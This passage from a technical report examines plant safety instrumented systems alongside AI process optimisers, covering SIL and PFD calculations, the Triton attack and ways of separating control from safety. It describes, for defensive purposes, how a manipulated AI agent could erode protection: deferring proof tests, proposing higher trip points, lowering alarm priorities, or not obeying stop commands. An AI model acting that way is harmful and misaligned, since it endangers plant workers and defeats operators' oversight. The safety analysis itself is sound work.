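A trip usually stays in force until someone resets it, so after a manipulation staff can restore trusted setpoints before restarting the reactor. If they reset the trip while the manipulated optimiser is still connected, it may drive the reactor towards the limit again.

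### Voting between sensors

A sensor can miss a real overheat, or it can read high and trigger an unnecessary shutdown. Many plants therefore install several sensors and have the logic solver combine their readings by voting. Suppose that at any moment each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real overheat and a 1% chance of falsely indicating one, and that the sensors fail independently.

| Rule for tripping | Chance of missing a real overheat | Chance of a false trip |
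|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Engineers often choose the last rule, called two-out-of-three voting, because it does well in both columns. However, the figures count only independent failures. If one in 20 of a sensor's missed overheats has a cause that affects all three sensors, such as the same calibration error, shared causes add 0.05% to the chance of missing an overheat, which is more than the 0.03% from independent failures. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* analyses a gas plant that uses this voting on three pressure sensors, and treats them as a single channel for this reason.

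Extra sensors don't make the shutdown valve more reliable, and the valve is often the weakest part. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, use failure rates that they describe as hypothetical but close to handbook values. The rates of dangerous undetected failures per million hours are 1 for a sensor, 0.1 for a logic solver and 3 for a shutdown valve. The valve accounts for 73% of the total and the sensor for 24%, so even perfect voting among sensors would remove only about a quarter of these failures.

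### Setting the trip point

Suppose the illustrative reactor suffers damage at 370 K and its high-temperature function trips at 360 K. The reactor is heating at 2 K per minute, and the response needs 2 minutes to take effect because the sensor lags, the valves take time to close and the reaction takes time to slow down. The highest temperature is then:

peak = trip point + heating rate × response time = 360 + 2 × 2 = 364 K

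This leaves 6 K before damage, a margin that engineers also express in minutes. The process safety time runs from the fault that starts a dangerous sequence to the harm, assuming no safety function acts. At 2 K per minute, the reactor takes 10 minutes to heat from 350 K to 370 K. It reaches the trip point after five minutes and the response takes two, which leaves three.

Assuming a steady 2 K per minute is optimistic, because a runaway reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. With the heat balance used earlier and plenty of unreacted material, a reactor heating at 2 K per minute at 360 K heats at about 3.7 K per minute by 364 K. The trip then limits the peak to about 366 K. Without a trip, the reactor would go from 360 K to 370 K in 2.6 minutes, instead of the 5 minutes it would take at a steady rate.

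If the feed is also 15% more concentrated, the reactor is heating at 2.8 K per minute when it passes 360 K. It reaches 370 K almost exactly 2 minutes later, just as the response takes effect, which leaves no margin even though the sensor, logic and valves have all worked as designed.

A manipulated optimiser could exploit this without touching the SIS, for example by changing a feed setpoint as well as a temperature setpoint. The trip point should therefore allow for the fastest heating the optimiser's setpoints can produce, which may be faster than in any ordinary fault. With a trip at 357 K, the reactor would peak at about 362 K even with the more concentrated feed. But 357 K is only 7 K above the normal operating temperature, so ordinary disturbances would trip the plant more often. Each trip interrupts production, and restarting a plant is also hazardous.

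### Proof tests, PFD and the SIL bands

A shutdown valve may stand open for years, so nobody notices if it has stuck. Staff look for such hidden failures with a proof test, in which they trigger the safety function and check that it works.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T the time between tests. For the illustrative reactor, λ is 0.02 a year and T is one year. Just after a test, the chance that the function has failed is close to zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about 0.02 just before the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the average over this interval:

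PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt ≈ λT/2 = 0.01

The standards group safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to King, a function's level is based on its probability of failure on demand (PFD) if the process rarely needs it, and on its rate of dangerous failures if the process needs it often.

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
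| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A PFD of 0.01 is at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing every six months would halve it to 0.005, within the SIL 2 band, although a SIL also sets requirements for the function's design and development process.

The formula assumes that a proof test finds every hidden failure, which is often untrue. For example, a test might move the valve a short distance without proving that it closes tightly. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, shows how to include partial tests in the calculation. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the illustrative function's failures, and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The PFD is then 0.019, with 0.009 from the failures that the yearly test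 finds and 0.01, more than half, from the failures that it misses.

### When manipulation raises the demand rate

An accident requires both a failed safety function and a demand, which is an occasion when the process needs that function to act. Ordinary faults might cause one demand in ten years. A manipulated optimiser could cause many more by repeatedly pushing the reactor to its trip point.

Let D be the number of demands a year, and suppose the function fails at time t after a test. The failure stays hidden for the remaining T − t unless a demand arrives first. If demands arrive at random, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − e^(−D(T−t)), and an accident follows. The failure is about equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so averaging over t and multiplying by λ gives the number of accidents a year:

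hazard rate = (λ/T) ∫₀ᵀ [1 − e^(−D(T−t))] dt = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

Many engineers use a shortcut, D × PFD. The table compares the two for the illustrative function.

| Demands a year, D | Shortcut, D × PFD | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.020 |

Both methods give about one accident in 1,000 years when there is one demand every ten years. If manipulation raises the rate to one demand a month, the full formula gives 0.018 accidents a year, or about one in 55 years. The risk is 19 times higher, even though nobody has tampered with the safety function.

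With monthly demands, multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 gives 0.12 accidents a year. This is impossible because the function fails only 0.02 times a year. The PFD is averaged over the whole year between tests, but a successful trip in March shows that the function was working then, so it is unlikely to have failed by April's demand. The chance of failure per demand is therefore about 0.0015, well below 0.01. Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* also derives an average PFD that depends on the demand rate, assuming that each demand serves as a test.

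Other formulas give much the same result. King uses λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)), from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, which in effect places every failure halfway between tests and gives 0.020 at 12 demands a year. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* covers low, medium and high demand in one expression. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) analysed a two-channel system and found that the standard PFD formulas increasingly overstate the risk as demands become more frequent.

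Overstating the risk only wastes money. In King's gas plant example, operators expected 22 demands a year on a function that protects a drum from bursting. The shortcut called for SIL 2, but the correct method showed that SIL 1 was enough. Designing for a low demand rate that turns out to be wrong is more dangerous. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, argues that process companies cannot check their predicted demand rates before a plant starts running, and that the accident rate may exceed the tolerable limit if the prediction is too low. An AI optimiser adds to this problem because its behaviour may change with every retraining, even without tampering.

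A higher demand rate can also change what IEC 61511, the main standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, requires. The standard classes anything above one demand a year as high demand. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that a SIL 2 function must tolerate one hardware fault in high demand, but need not tolerate any in low demand. A plant that met SIL 2 with a single shutdown valve might no longer comply once its optimiser began to cause several trips a year. Designers may not be looking for this, as only 8 of the 273 process plant functions in five samples that King collected were in high demand.

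More frequent testing helps only to a limited extent. For the illustrative function, testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the risk 12-fold when there is one demand every ten years, but only 2.5-fold when there is one a month. In an example by Lundteigen and colleagues, a function with 20 demands a year would need about 36 proof tests a year to meet its target. They consider this unrealistic, partly because so many tests would wear out the equipment.

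A log of demands on the safety system may be more useful. If a plant expects one trip in ten years and has three in three months, staff should examine the optimiser and its data, even though every trip worked. The log needs to be stored where the optimiser's accounts cannot alter it.

### An attacker who waits for a bypass

Staff sometimes have to bypass a safety function, which means disabling it temporarily for testing or repair. If they bypass the illustrative reactor's function for eight hours a year, it is disabled 0.09% of the time. For accidental demands, this adds only about 0.0009 to a PFD of 0.01.

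If an attacker waits for those eight hours, the PFD is 1. The hazard formula assumes that demands arrive independently of whether the function is working, and the attacker has broken that assumption. Better estimates of D or λ cannot fix the formula, because the outcome now depends on whether an attacker can find out about the bypass and act before it ends. The attacker might learn of it from a maintenance schedule, or from status signals that the SIS sends to the basic control system.

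StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) point out in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* that safety calculations assume that the people who use the control system are honest and well-intentioned. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is still a fair measure of how well the plant maintains its equipment, but it does not measure the chance of surviving an attack.

Staff could still prevent the optimiser from causing harm during a bypass by disconnecting its write access beforehand and returning the reactor to a setpoint that is safe without the bypassed safety function. They would have to do this without relying on the optimiser, since a manipulated optimiser might not carry out a stop command.

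### Harm that no trip prevents

An SIS has functions only for the hazards that engineers identified. Suppose the illustrative reactor's only safety function is a high-temperature trip. A manipulated optimiser lowers the setpoint to 345 K, which slows the reaction to 69% of its speed at 350 K, while the feed continues at the same rate. Unreacted material builds up, but the reactor looks unusually safe because its temperature is low. When the temperature later rises, this material also reacts, and the reactor may heat up faster than the trip point allows for.

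The function also cannot respond to combinations of variables that it does not compare. With the more concentrated feed, the cooling can no longer keep up above about 351.7 K, but the SIS does not act until 360 K, which may be too late. Engineers could add a function that trips when the coolant is at full flow and the reactor is still getting hotter. This would act much earlier, but it would add another sensor to test and another possible cause of false trips.

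Slow damage may never cause a demand either. If the cooling can hold the reactor at 359 K, just below the trip point, the wall would last about 10 years instead of 20 at the corrosion rate assumed earlier.

Some harm also happens quickly below the trip point. A side reaction might produce a toxic gas at 356 K, or a batch of medicine might spoil. A trip at 360 K would protect the vessel but prevent neither. An attacker who only wants to stop production may deliberately cause trips, because a working SIS will then shut the plant down.

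### Coordinating predictive control with the safety system

In most plants, the control system and the SIS operate independently. This protects the SIS but can make the controllers respond wrongly during a trip. When the SIS closes the feed valve, an optimiser that receives no trip signal may raise the temperature setpoint to compensate for the lost production. A PID controller's integral term also keeps growing while the reactor is cold, so the controller may overshoot on restart unless the designers have limited that term.

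Researchers have therefore studied controllers that respond to the SIS. One study simulated the reaction of methyl isocyanate with water, which caused the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India. As Tantawy and colleagues summarise it, large disturbances in the feed drove the reactor towards thermal runaway, and the researchers gave the model predictive control (MPC) software a specific action to take once the safety system activated. The two then worked towards the same result.

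The same approach can help with ordinary controllers. *On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems* (2018) describes a simulated high-pressure drum with a relief valve, in which one controller performed better when its tuning changed according to whether the safety system was on or off. Albalawi's *Safe Model Predictive Control Formulations Ensuring Process Operational Safety* focuses on avoiding the trip, with MPC designs that optimise for profit while keeping the process inside a defined safety region.

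This research focuses on disturbances and economics, with little on security. A manipulated optimiser may not take the agreed action, so the SIS must be able to reach a safe state without its help. Coordination also adds signals that an intruder could forge. For example, a false report that the relief valve is open may cause the controller to switch to tuning that is wrong for normal operation. The plant can limit this risk by letting status information flow only from the SIS to the controller, and by having engineers check that the reactor stays safe if the controller acts on a false signal.

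### Learned components inside a safety function

The functions described so far compare a measurement with a fixed number. A learned component could recognise a pattern across dozens of measurements. In the illustrative reactor, it might detect the early signs of a runaway at 355 K, about five minutes before the temperature trip. It could also respond to dangerous combinations of measurements that nobody had written into a rule. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, notes that engineers often use AI where a phenomenon is too complex for a scientific model. A conventional function may not be possible in such cases.

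That argument is weaker where engineers already understand the physics. A rule that compares coolant flow with the temperature trend would detect the same runaway early, and an engineer could check the rule by hand.

The main argument against using a learned component in a safety instrumented system is that it is hard to prove reliable enough. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, notes that the typical accuracy targets for AI models, 80% to 99%, fall short of the hazard rates that SILs require. The two measures cannot be compared directly, because accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and a hazard rate is the number of failures per hour. If a learned component recognised 99% of real overheats, its PFD would be 0.01, the same as the illustrative function's.

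Collecting the evidence would be much harder. To show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 0.01, the component would have to respond correctly to about 300 independent and realistic demands in a row. For a PFD below 0.001, it would need about 3,000. A reactor that overheats once in ten years would not produce that many demands, so most would have to come from a simulator, which may have errors of its own. An attacker would also choose cases deliberately, so good results on random cases may be weak evidence of how the component would respond to an attack, as in the robot experiment by Fan and colleagues.

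Conventional safety software has a similar problem, because engineers cannot measure a failure rate for a design error as they can for a valve. The standards therefore require more rigorous development methods at higher SILs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that these methods are not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Retraining makes the problem worse. ISO/IEC warns that a model that keeps improving moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

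One compromise is to let the learned component trip the plant early while the conventional function keeps its own sensor, logic and fixed limit. If the learned component fails to detect a runaway, the plant still has the protection it had before. An intruder who manipulates the learned component can cause expensive false trips but cannot stop the conventional function from tripping the plant. This seems the best use of learned components in reactor protection at present, as long as the plant does not count them towards the required SIL or relax the conventional function because of them.

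### What the standards currently allow

The ISO/IEC report classifies AI by how close it is to the safety function. Level A covers AI inside the safety system, and Level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop it. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing the demand rate. Level D covers AI whose behaviour is separated and controlled well enough that it has no effect on the safety function. An optimiser that writes reactor setpoints would normally belong in Level C, even if it has no connection to the SIS, because it can still push the reactor to its trip point.

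The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is available yet for Class III. A small model with a known physical basis might qualify for Class I, but a large neural network probably would not. The report gives guidance and does not set requirements. It notes that some international safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

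IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, is about to change. The second edition dates from 2010, and voting on Part 1 of the third closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

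The draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment applies to Class I software. It also applies to Class II software, but only with extra requirements from another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI describes the draft of Part 3, on software, as applying to Class III as well, and refers readers to the ISO/IEC documents for details. It is unclear whether this difference will remain in the final text, which IEC has not yet published. Either way, the new edition leaves most of the detail on AI to other documents.

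IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to separate security standards for protective measures. A plant could therefore comply with IEC 61508 on paper and still have a poorly protected safety instrumented system if it applies those other standards less carefully.

IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 with its 2017 amendment. That edition requires a security risk assessment, but StJohn-Green and Wetherill criticise it for not defining what the assessment should contain or when to carry it out. They recommend assessing the risk continuously, because a newly discovered vulnerability can change it overnight.

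ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance in the 2024 report into requirements. According to BSI, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on the draft of Part 3, which gives worked examples, closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project page. A process plant that wants to put a neural network inside a trip function today would therefore have to build much of the safety case itself and persuade an assessor to accept it.

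## When one intrusion reaches both the optimiser and the safety system

Engineers call two protection layers independent if a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. They can then multiply probabilities. For example, if a safety function faces one demand in ten years and has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, they estimate about one accident in 1,000 years. If a single intrusion can both cause the demand and disable the safety function, this calculation is wrong and the real risk may be far higher.

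StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who wants to cause a major accident by making a storage tank overflow. The employee would have to defeat both the control system that normally stops the filling and the safety system behind it. StJohn-Green and Wetherill consider this relatively simple for someone who knows the instruments and can get to them, which is why plants have fences, locks and staff vetting. On a networked plant, however, an attacker may be able to reach both systems from another country, with no risk of being caught in the accident.

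The example is a thought experiment, so it can't be used to estimate how often this might happen, but it applies directly to an optimiser that sets the tank's target level. Anyone who manipulates that optimiser has already overcome the control system and has only the safety system left to defeat.

### What plants share between control and safety

Suppose the illustrative reactor has a single temperature transmitter that sends its reading to both the basic control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS). Someone changes its calibration so it reads 5 K low. With the setpoint at 350 K, the controller warms the reactor towards a true 355 K. If the reactor holds plenty of unreacted material, the cooling reaches its maximum at 353.6 K and the temperature keeps climbing. The false reading has created a demand on the safety function and also delays the response, because the 360 K trip now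 acts at a true 365 K.

At 365 K the reaction gives off 1.41 times as much heat as at 360 K. If the heating rate grows in proportion, from 2 K to about 2.8 K per minute, and the response again takes 2 minutes, the result is:

peak = 365 + 2.8 × 2 = 370.6 K

This is above the 370 K at which the reactor is damaged. The estimate is optimistic, because the cooling is already at its maximum and cannot remove any of the extra heat. On the fuller heat balance, the reactor passes 370 K less than a minute after the trip. With a separate, accurate transmitter, the SIS would have tripped at a true 360 K and limited the peak to about 366 K.

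Sensors are the easiest shared part to spot on a drawing. An engineering workstation, the computer on which staff write and load controller programs, may be harder to notice. If it can program both the basic control system and the SIS, an intruder who takes it over can change both, however well the plant has separated the controllers. An administrator account that works on both systems has the same effect, as does a shared network with unrestricted traffic.

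Suppliers can also undo the separation. One contractor may maintain both systems with the same laptop, or one vendor may have remote access to both. Even controllers from different vendors may contain the same flawed software library. StJohn-Green and Wetherill explain that engineers build digital equipment from layers of ready-made components, and that the people who assemble the final system usually don't know those components' flaws. A plant owner may therefore be unable to tell that two products share a weakness.

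Separate equipment also gives no protection during a maintenance bypass, if the intruder can find out when it takes place.

### Routes through an AI agent

An AI may be able to weaken the safety system without being connected to it. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, lists delayed maintenance and altered alarm priorities among the ways a compromised AI could reduce a plant's safety margin. Each change may look reasonable, and the plant may keep running normally while the changes add up. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues from experience and does not report incidents.

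This could happen through proof tests. Suppose an agent that schedules maintenance keeps postponing the yearly test of the illustrative safety function because production is busy, until the interval reaches three years. The PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, although nobody has touched the SIS. The agent may also decide when staff bypass the function for testing. An intruder who manipulates both this agent and the optimiser could then have the agent schedule a bypass at a convenient time instead of waiting for one.

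An agent that is allowed to propose trip settings could do more harm with a smaller change. Suppose it recommends raising the reactor's trip point from 360 K to 362 K to reduce false trips. Heating accelerates in a runaway, and on the fuller heat balance the reactor would reach 370 K about 1.8 minutes after the trip, just before the 2-minute response takes effect. The change would remove the whole margin, but a careless reviewer who assumed a steady heating rate of 2 K per minute would calculate a peak of only 366 K and approve it.

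Changes to alarm management affect safety less directly. If an agent lowers the priority of the alarm for maximum coolant flow, operators may miss the sign that the reactor is running out of cooling capacity. The trip still works, but operators lose the time they would have had to act before it.

These permissions often belong to different products from the optimiser, and each may look harmless in its own security review. The plant therefore needs to assess what a single intruder could change through all of its AI tools together. It can also set fixed bounds, such as a maximum test interval, in a system that no agent can edit. When an agent proposes raising a trip point, lengthening a test interval or lowering an alarm's priority, safety engineers should redo the calculation with figures that do not come from the agent.

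### Why better components help so little

Let c be the chance that an intruder who controls the optimiser can also disable the safety function. If the intruder fails, the function still has its ordinary chance of not working, so the total is:

failure probability = c + (1 − c) × PFD

If c is 5% for the illustrative reactor and the PFD is 0.01, the function fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.95%, of such attacks. The table compares this failure rate with the rates under three possible improvements.

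| Protection against an intruder who controls the optimiser | Chance that the protection fails |
|---|---|
| One safety function, PFD 0.01 | 0.0595 |
| One safety function, PFD 0.001 | 0.0510 |
| Two safety functions, PFD 0.01 each, which the same login can disable | 0.0501 |
| One safety function and a relief valve, PFD 0.01 each, with the valve out of the intruder's reach | 0.0006 |

Making the equipment ten times more reliable, which could mean extra sensors and valves and more frequent tests, reduces the failure probability by only 14%. A duplicate safety function does only slightly better. Reducing c from 5% to 1% would cut the probability to 0.02 without improving the equipment. The relief valve makes by far the largest difference, because the intruder's login has no effect on it.

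The 5% is invented, and no plant has the records to estimate c properly. Any estimate also has to include the chance that the intruder finds the function already bypassed. Even so, for any value of c much larger than the PFD, spending on reliability adds little protection against an attack.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders got into the SIS of a large industrial plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. Accounts differ on what the plant was. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* and a joint CISA, FBI and DOE advisory, *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), both describe a foreign refinery. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), published the same day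 as the advisory, refers to a petrochemical plant. Risktec's *Cyber-security meets functional safety* calls it a power station.

Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study based on public reports, names the site as Petro Rabigh. An E&E News investigation describes it as a complex on the Red Sea coast that both refines oil and makes petrochemicals. "Refinery" and "petrochemical plant" are therefore both reasonable descriptions, but "power station" appears to be a mistake.

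The intruders were in the company's business network by May 2017. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, they used stolen credentials and a server that stored plant data to reach an engineering workstation. It belonged to the plant's ordinary control system but was also connected to the SIS. The safety controllers had physical keys that staff had to turn to "program" before anyone could load new code. Staff had left some of the keys in that position, and the intruders installed the malware on those controllers.

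On 2 June, an early version of the malware caused one safety controller to shut down part of the plant. Engineers from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the controller and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The plant restarted after about a week. Analysts who spoke to E&E News considered this a missed opportunity, as the intruders kept their access for another two months.

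The second shutdown, on 4 August, involved six safety controllers. Idaho National Laboratory explains that each controller had redundant processors, and that the safe shutdown began when the code on them failed a validation check. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The plant was offline for about ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue, but was not physically damaged.

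The safety controllers therefore did what their designers intended when their processors disagreed. The intruders' mistake triggered this response, and a version of their code without the bugs might have stayed hidden until the plant needed the SIS. Control room staff had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to E&E News. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the first investigation, said the worst case could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions. This is plausible because the compromised system monitored equipment for sulphur recovery and burner management.

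Triton could not have caused that harm alone. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the malware, points out that a degraded safety system does not make a correctly running process misbehave. Someone would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state. The intruders had access to the control system's workstation, so they may have been able to do this, but none of these accounts establishes that they tried. None mentions an AI optimiser. If a plant has an optimiser with write access, manipulating it would be another way to push the process into a dangerous state.

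The intruders' aim is still uncertain. Mandiant's incident responders, quoted by Security Affairs, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had accidentally shut the plant down. The US indictment alleges that the intruders designed the malware to stop the safety systems working while those systems still appeared normal. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute and has charged an employee of the institute, but no court has tested the allegations. In *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system*, Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021) go further than the investigators and write that the attackers tried to trigger a cascading explosion.

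E&E News reports that when the company changed passwords and added login codes sent by text message, the intruders altered phone numbers in its contact lists so that they received the codes. A separate login for the SIS would have given little protection if it had relied on the same lists. The FBI says that after the August shutdown, the intruders broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

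### Safeguards that an intruder can use

Iaiani and colleagues studied how someone who already controls a plant's basic control system and SIS could cause an outage or physical damage. In one example, an intruder causes a local shutdown by raising the liquid level in a separator, a vessel that splits a mixture into gas and liquid. Changing a setpoint so that a valve closes might be enough to do this. They applied their method to an offshore oil and gas compression plant and found that manipulating a few components, or even one, could have severe results. They also found that the SIS was the most critical system on the network.

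One reason is that an intruder who controls the safety system can both disable its protection and use active safeguards, such as automatic shutdown valves, to cause the events they should prevent. Suppose the illustrative reactor has shutdown valves on both its feed and its outlet, like the test plant that Tantawy and colleagues built. If an intruder closed only the outlet valve while the feed kept flowing, the vessel would overfill.

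Ordinary safety studies may overlook such combinations because random faults would rarely produce them. Iaiani and colleagues also point out that some dangerous states cannot be reached through the control system, so assuming the worst case everywhere exaggerates the risk. Their study is qualitative and assumes the intruder has already overcome every network defence, so it identifies what an intruder could do but not how likely anyone is to get that far.

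### Separation and its costs

A separate transmitter for the SIS would have prevented the 370.6 K peak. It costs money to buy, calibrate and test, and adds another possible source of false trips. It also needs its own connection and, ideally, a different person or tool to calibrate it. Otherwise the same mistake or intruder may affect both transmitters.

One-way data links let the optimiser and the operators receive data from the SIS without being able to change it. The hardware can send data in only one direction, so an attacker with a stolen password cannot reverse the flow. The FBI recommends such a gateway for any application that needs data from the SIS. However, engineers cannot diagnose or reprogram the safety controllers remotely, so they may have to travel to the site in the middle of the night. The link also does not block malware carried on a USB stick, so the FBI advises scanning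 any portable media before use on the safety network. CISA, FBI and DOE say plants should not let vendors connect their own devices to the control network.

Physical key switches are cheap, but they don't protect a safety controller if staff leave them in the wrong position, as happened in the Triton attack. ICS-CERT notes that plants sometimes need to reprogram their safety controllers fairly often as the process changes, so the key can rarely stay in "run" permanently. Staff who have to fetch the key from a locked cabinet each time may be tempted to leave it in the switch. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode.

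A hard-wired trip uses no software, so a remote intruder cannot reprogram it. For example, a temperature switch can cut the power to the feed valve, which a spring then closes. StJohn-Green and Wetherill observe that an engineer can work out the logic of a relay panel by following the wires, unlike that of modern digital equipment. But changing the trip point may require someone to adjust or replace a part, and the circuit may not report its own faults. A hard-wired trip is also poor at detecting combinations of temperature, flow and concentration, so it suits a few simple limits whose breach would have severe consequences.

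A spring-loaded relief valve is even simpler, since the pressure in the vessel opens it. It has to be large enough and discharge somewhere safe, such as a flare or a catch tank. Engineers usually size it for a list of foreseeable faults, and a manipulated optimiser might create a combination that is not on the list, such as a high temperature with a concentrated feed. The valve also protects only against high pressure, so it did not save the compressors at the refrigeration plant in Israel.

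Using different technologies for control and safety makes it less likely that one vulnerability affects both. The intruders had tailored Triton to a particular controller model and a small range of software versions, so it would not have worked unchanged on other equipment, but the FBI warns that someone could design a similar attack against other safety systems. Using two technologies requires two sets of spare parts and two training courses, and it gives maintenance staff more chances to make a mistake. The security benefit is lost if a single workstation programs both systems.

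Applying every one of these measures to every safety function would make a plant expensive and awkward to run. Risktec warns that a plant may overspend on a hypothetical threat, because engineers define safety integrity levels precisely while security levels depend much more on judgement. It advises considering safety and security together from the start, when it is still cheap to leave out a data connection that the SIS doesn't need. That requires someone with authority over both. StJohn-Green writes in *If it is not secure, it is not safe* that in many organisations the two have no common management below the board, and that by the time an issue reaches the board it is far too late for detailed design decisions.

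Plants should first address the hazards that could kill people. For the example reactor, a separate transmitter, a key switch kept in the "run" position and one hard-wired trip or relief valve would probably achieve more than raising the integrity level of the existing function. Less serious hazards, such as a spoiled batch, may not justify more than separate logins and a restricted network.

### Optimiser and protector

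Koelemij argues that an autonomous system should never be both optimiser and protector. The argument contrasts AI safety, where much of the work tries to make the model trustworthy, with process safety, where engineers assume that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong and check whether the plant would stay safe anyway. Koelemij adds that someone may deliberately lead an AI to make unsafe decisions while it seems to work normally. If that AI also protects the plant, the same manipulation may stop it from recognising the danger.

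In Koelemij's view, AI may optimise, advise and coordinate, as long as people can limit, monitor, validate and override it. It must not change trip settings or shutdown logic, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. The protection layers should be separate from the AI and deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response.

Combining the control and safety systems has practical advantages. Engineers learn one set of tools, operators see control and safety information in one place, and the controller can respond sensibly when the SIS trips. StJohn-Green and Wetherill report that some vendors claim integrated systems still provide enough independence. They doubt that this can be shown for security, because the claim depends on assumptions about undiscovered vulnerabilities. A combined system might be independent enough to handle random faults but not to withstand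 an attack. After the 2017 attack on the safety system, at least one vendor advised customers not to leave the SIS permanently connected to the control network.

Most of the practical benefits need information to flow from the SIS to the controller, and a one-way link can provide that. Such a link rules out conveniences for engineers, such as programming both systems from one desk, but the Triton intruders used that kind of arrangement. Koelemij has the stronger case on this point, at least for plants where a runaway reaction or toxic release is possible.

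If one AI model both optimises the reactor and decides when to trip it, anyone who fully controls the model can disable the protection, so c is close to 100%. With separate systems, c may still be 5% or more, but the plant can work to reduce it.

Requiring protection to be deterministic matters less. The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh ran conventional logic, and the intruders still got in. A deterministic function is easier to test and verify, but it gives no protection against someone who can rewrite it. An ordinary optimiser with permission to change trip settings would be as dangerous as an AI with the same permission. Koelemij's own claim that the risk comes more from authority than from capability supports this.

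"Never" may also be too strong if it excludes AI that can only add protection, such as a learned component that trips the reactor early alongside the conventional function. The language model in Alhazmi's experiment could also shut the plant down in an orderly way, which is useful if it detects a fault that nothing else has caught. With either permission, a manipulated AI could cause needless shutdowns but could not stop a real trip. A more workable rule is that an AI may add to the plant's existing protection but never reduce it.

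A plant may not be able to afford to replace an existing integrated system, but it can still add a relief valve or a hard-wired trip outside that system for its worst hazards. It can also refuse the optimiser write access until those protections are in place.

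## Human approval, shutdown and updates: where safety and security conflict

If an optimiser has no write access, an operator has to judge each recommendation and enter any setpoint they approve. Official guidance favours such human oversight, although the language model in Alhazmi's simulation kept the plant within its limits without human oversight. Approval protects the plant only if the operator has information that an intruder has not altered, and the time and skill to use it.

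### What an operator needs to judge a recommendation

Suppose the false analyser reading leads the optimiser to recommend raising the example reactor's temperature from 350 K to 355 K. The screen shows the reading, the target and the predicted result, which are all consistent with each other. A careful operator who checks the arithmetic will find it correct and approve the change, so the approval adds no protection.

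To judge the recommendation, the operator needs to know which measurement prompted it, how far the setpoint has already moved from its approved value, and how much spare cooling would remain. At 355 K, there would be no spare cooling if the reactor held plenty of unreacted material. The operator also needs at least one reading from outside the optimiser's data. A laboratory sample showing 90% conversion would reveal that the analyser's reading is false. The laboratory result might take half an hour, but a change meant to earn more money can wait that long. A recommendation should therefore lapse if nobody approves it, but a safety trip should never wait for approval.

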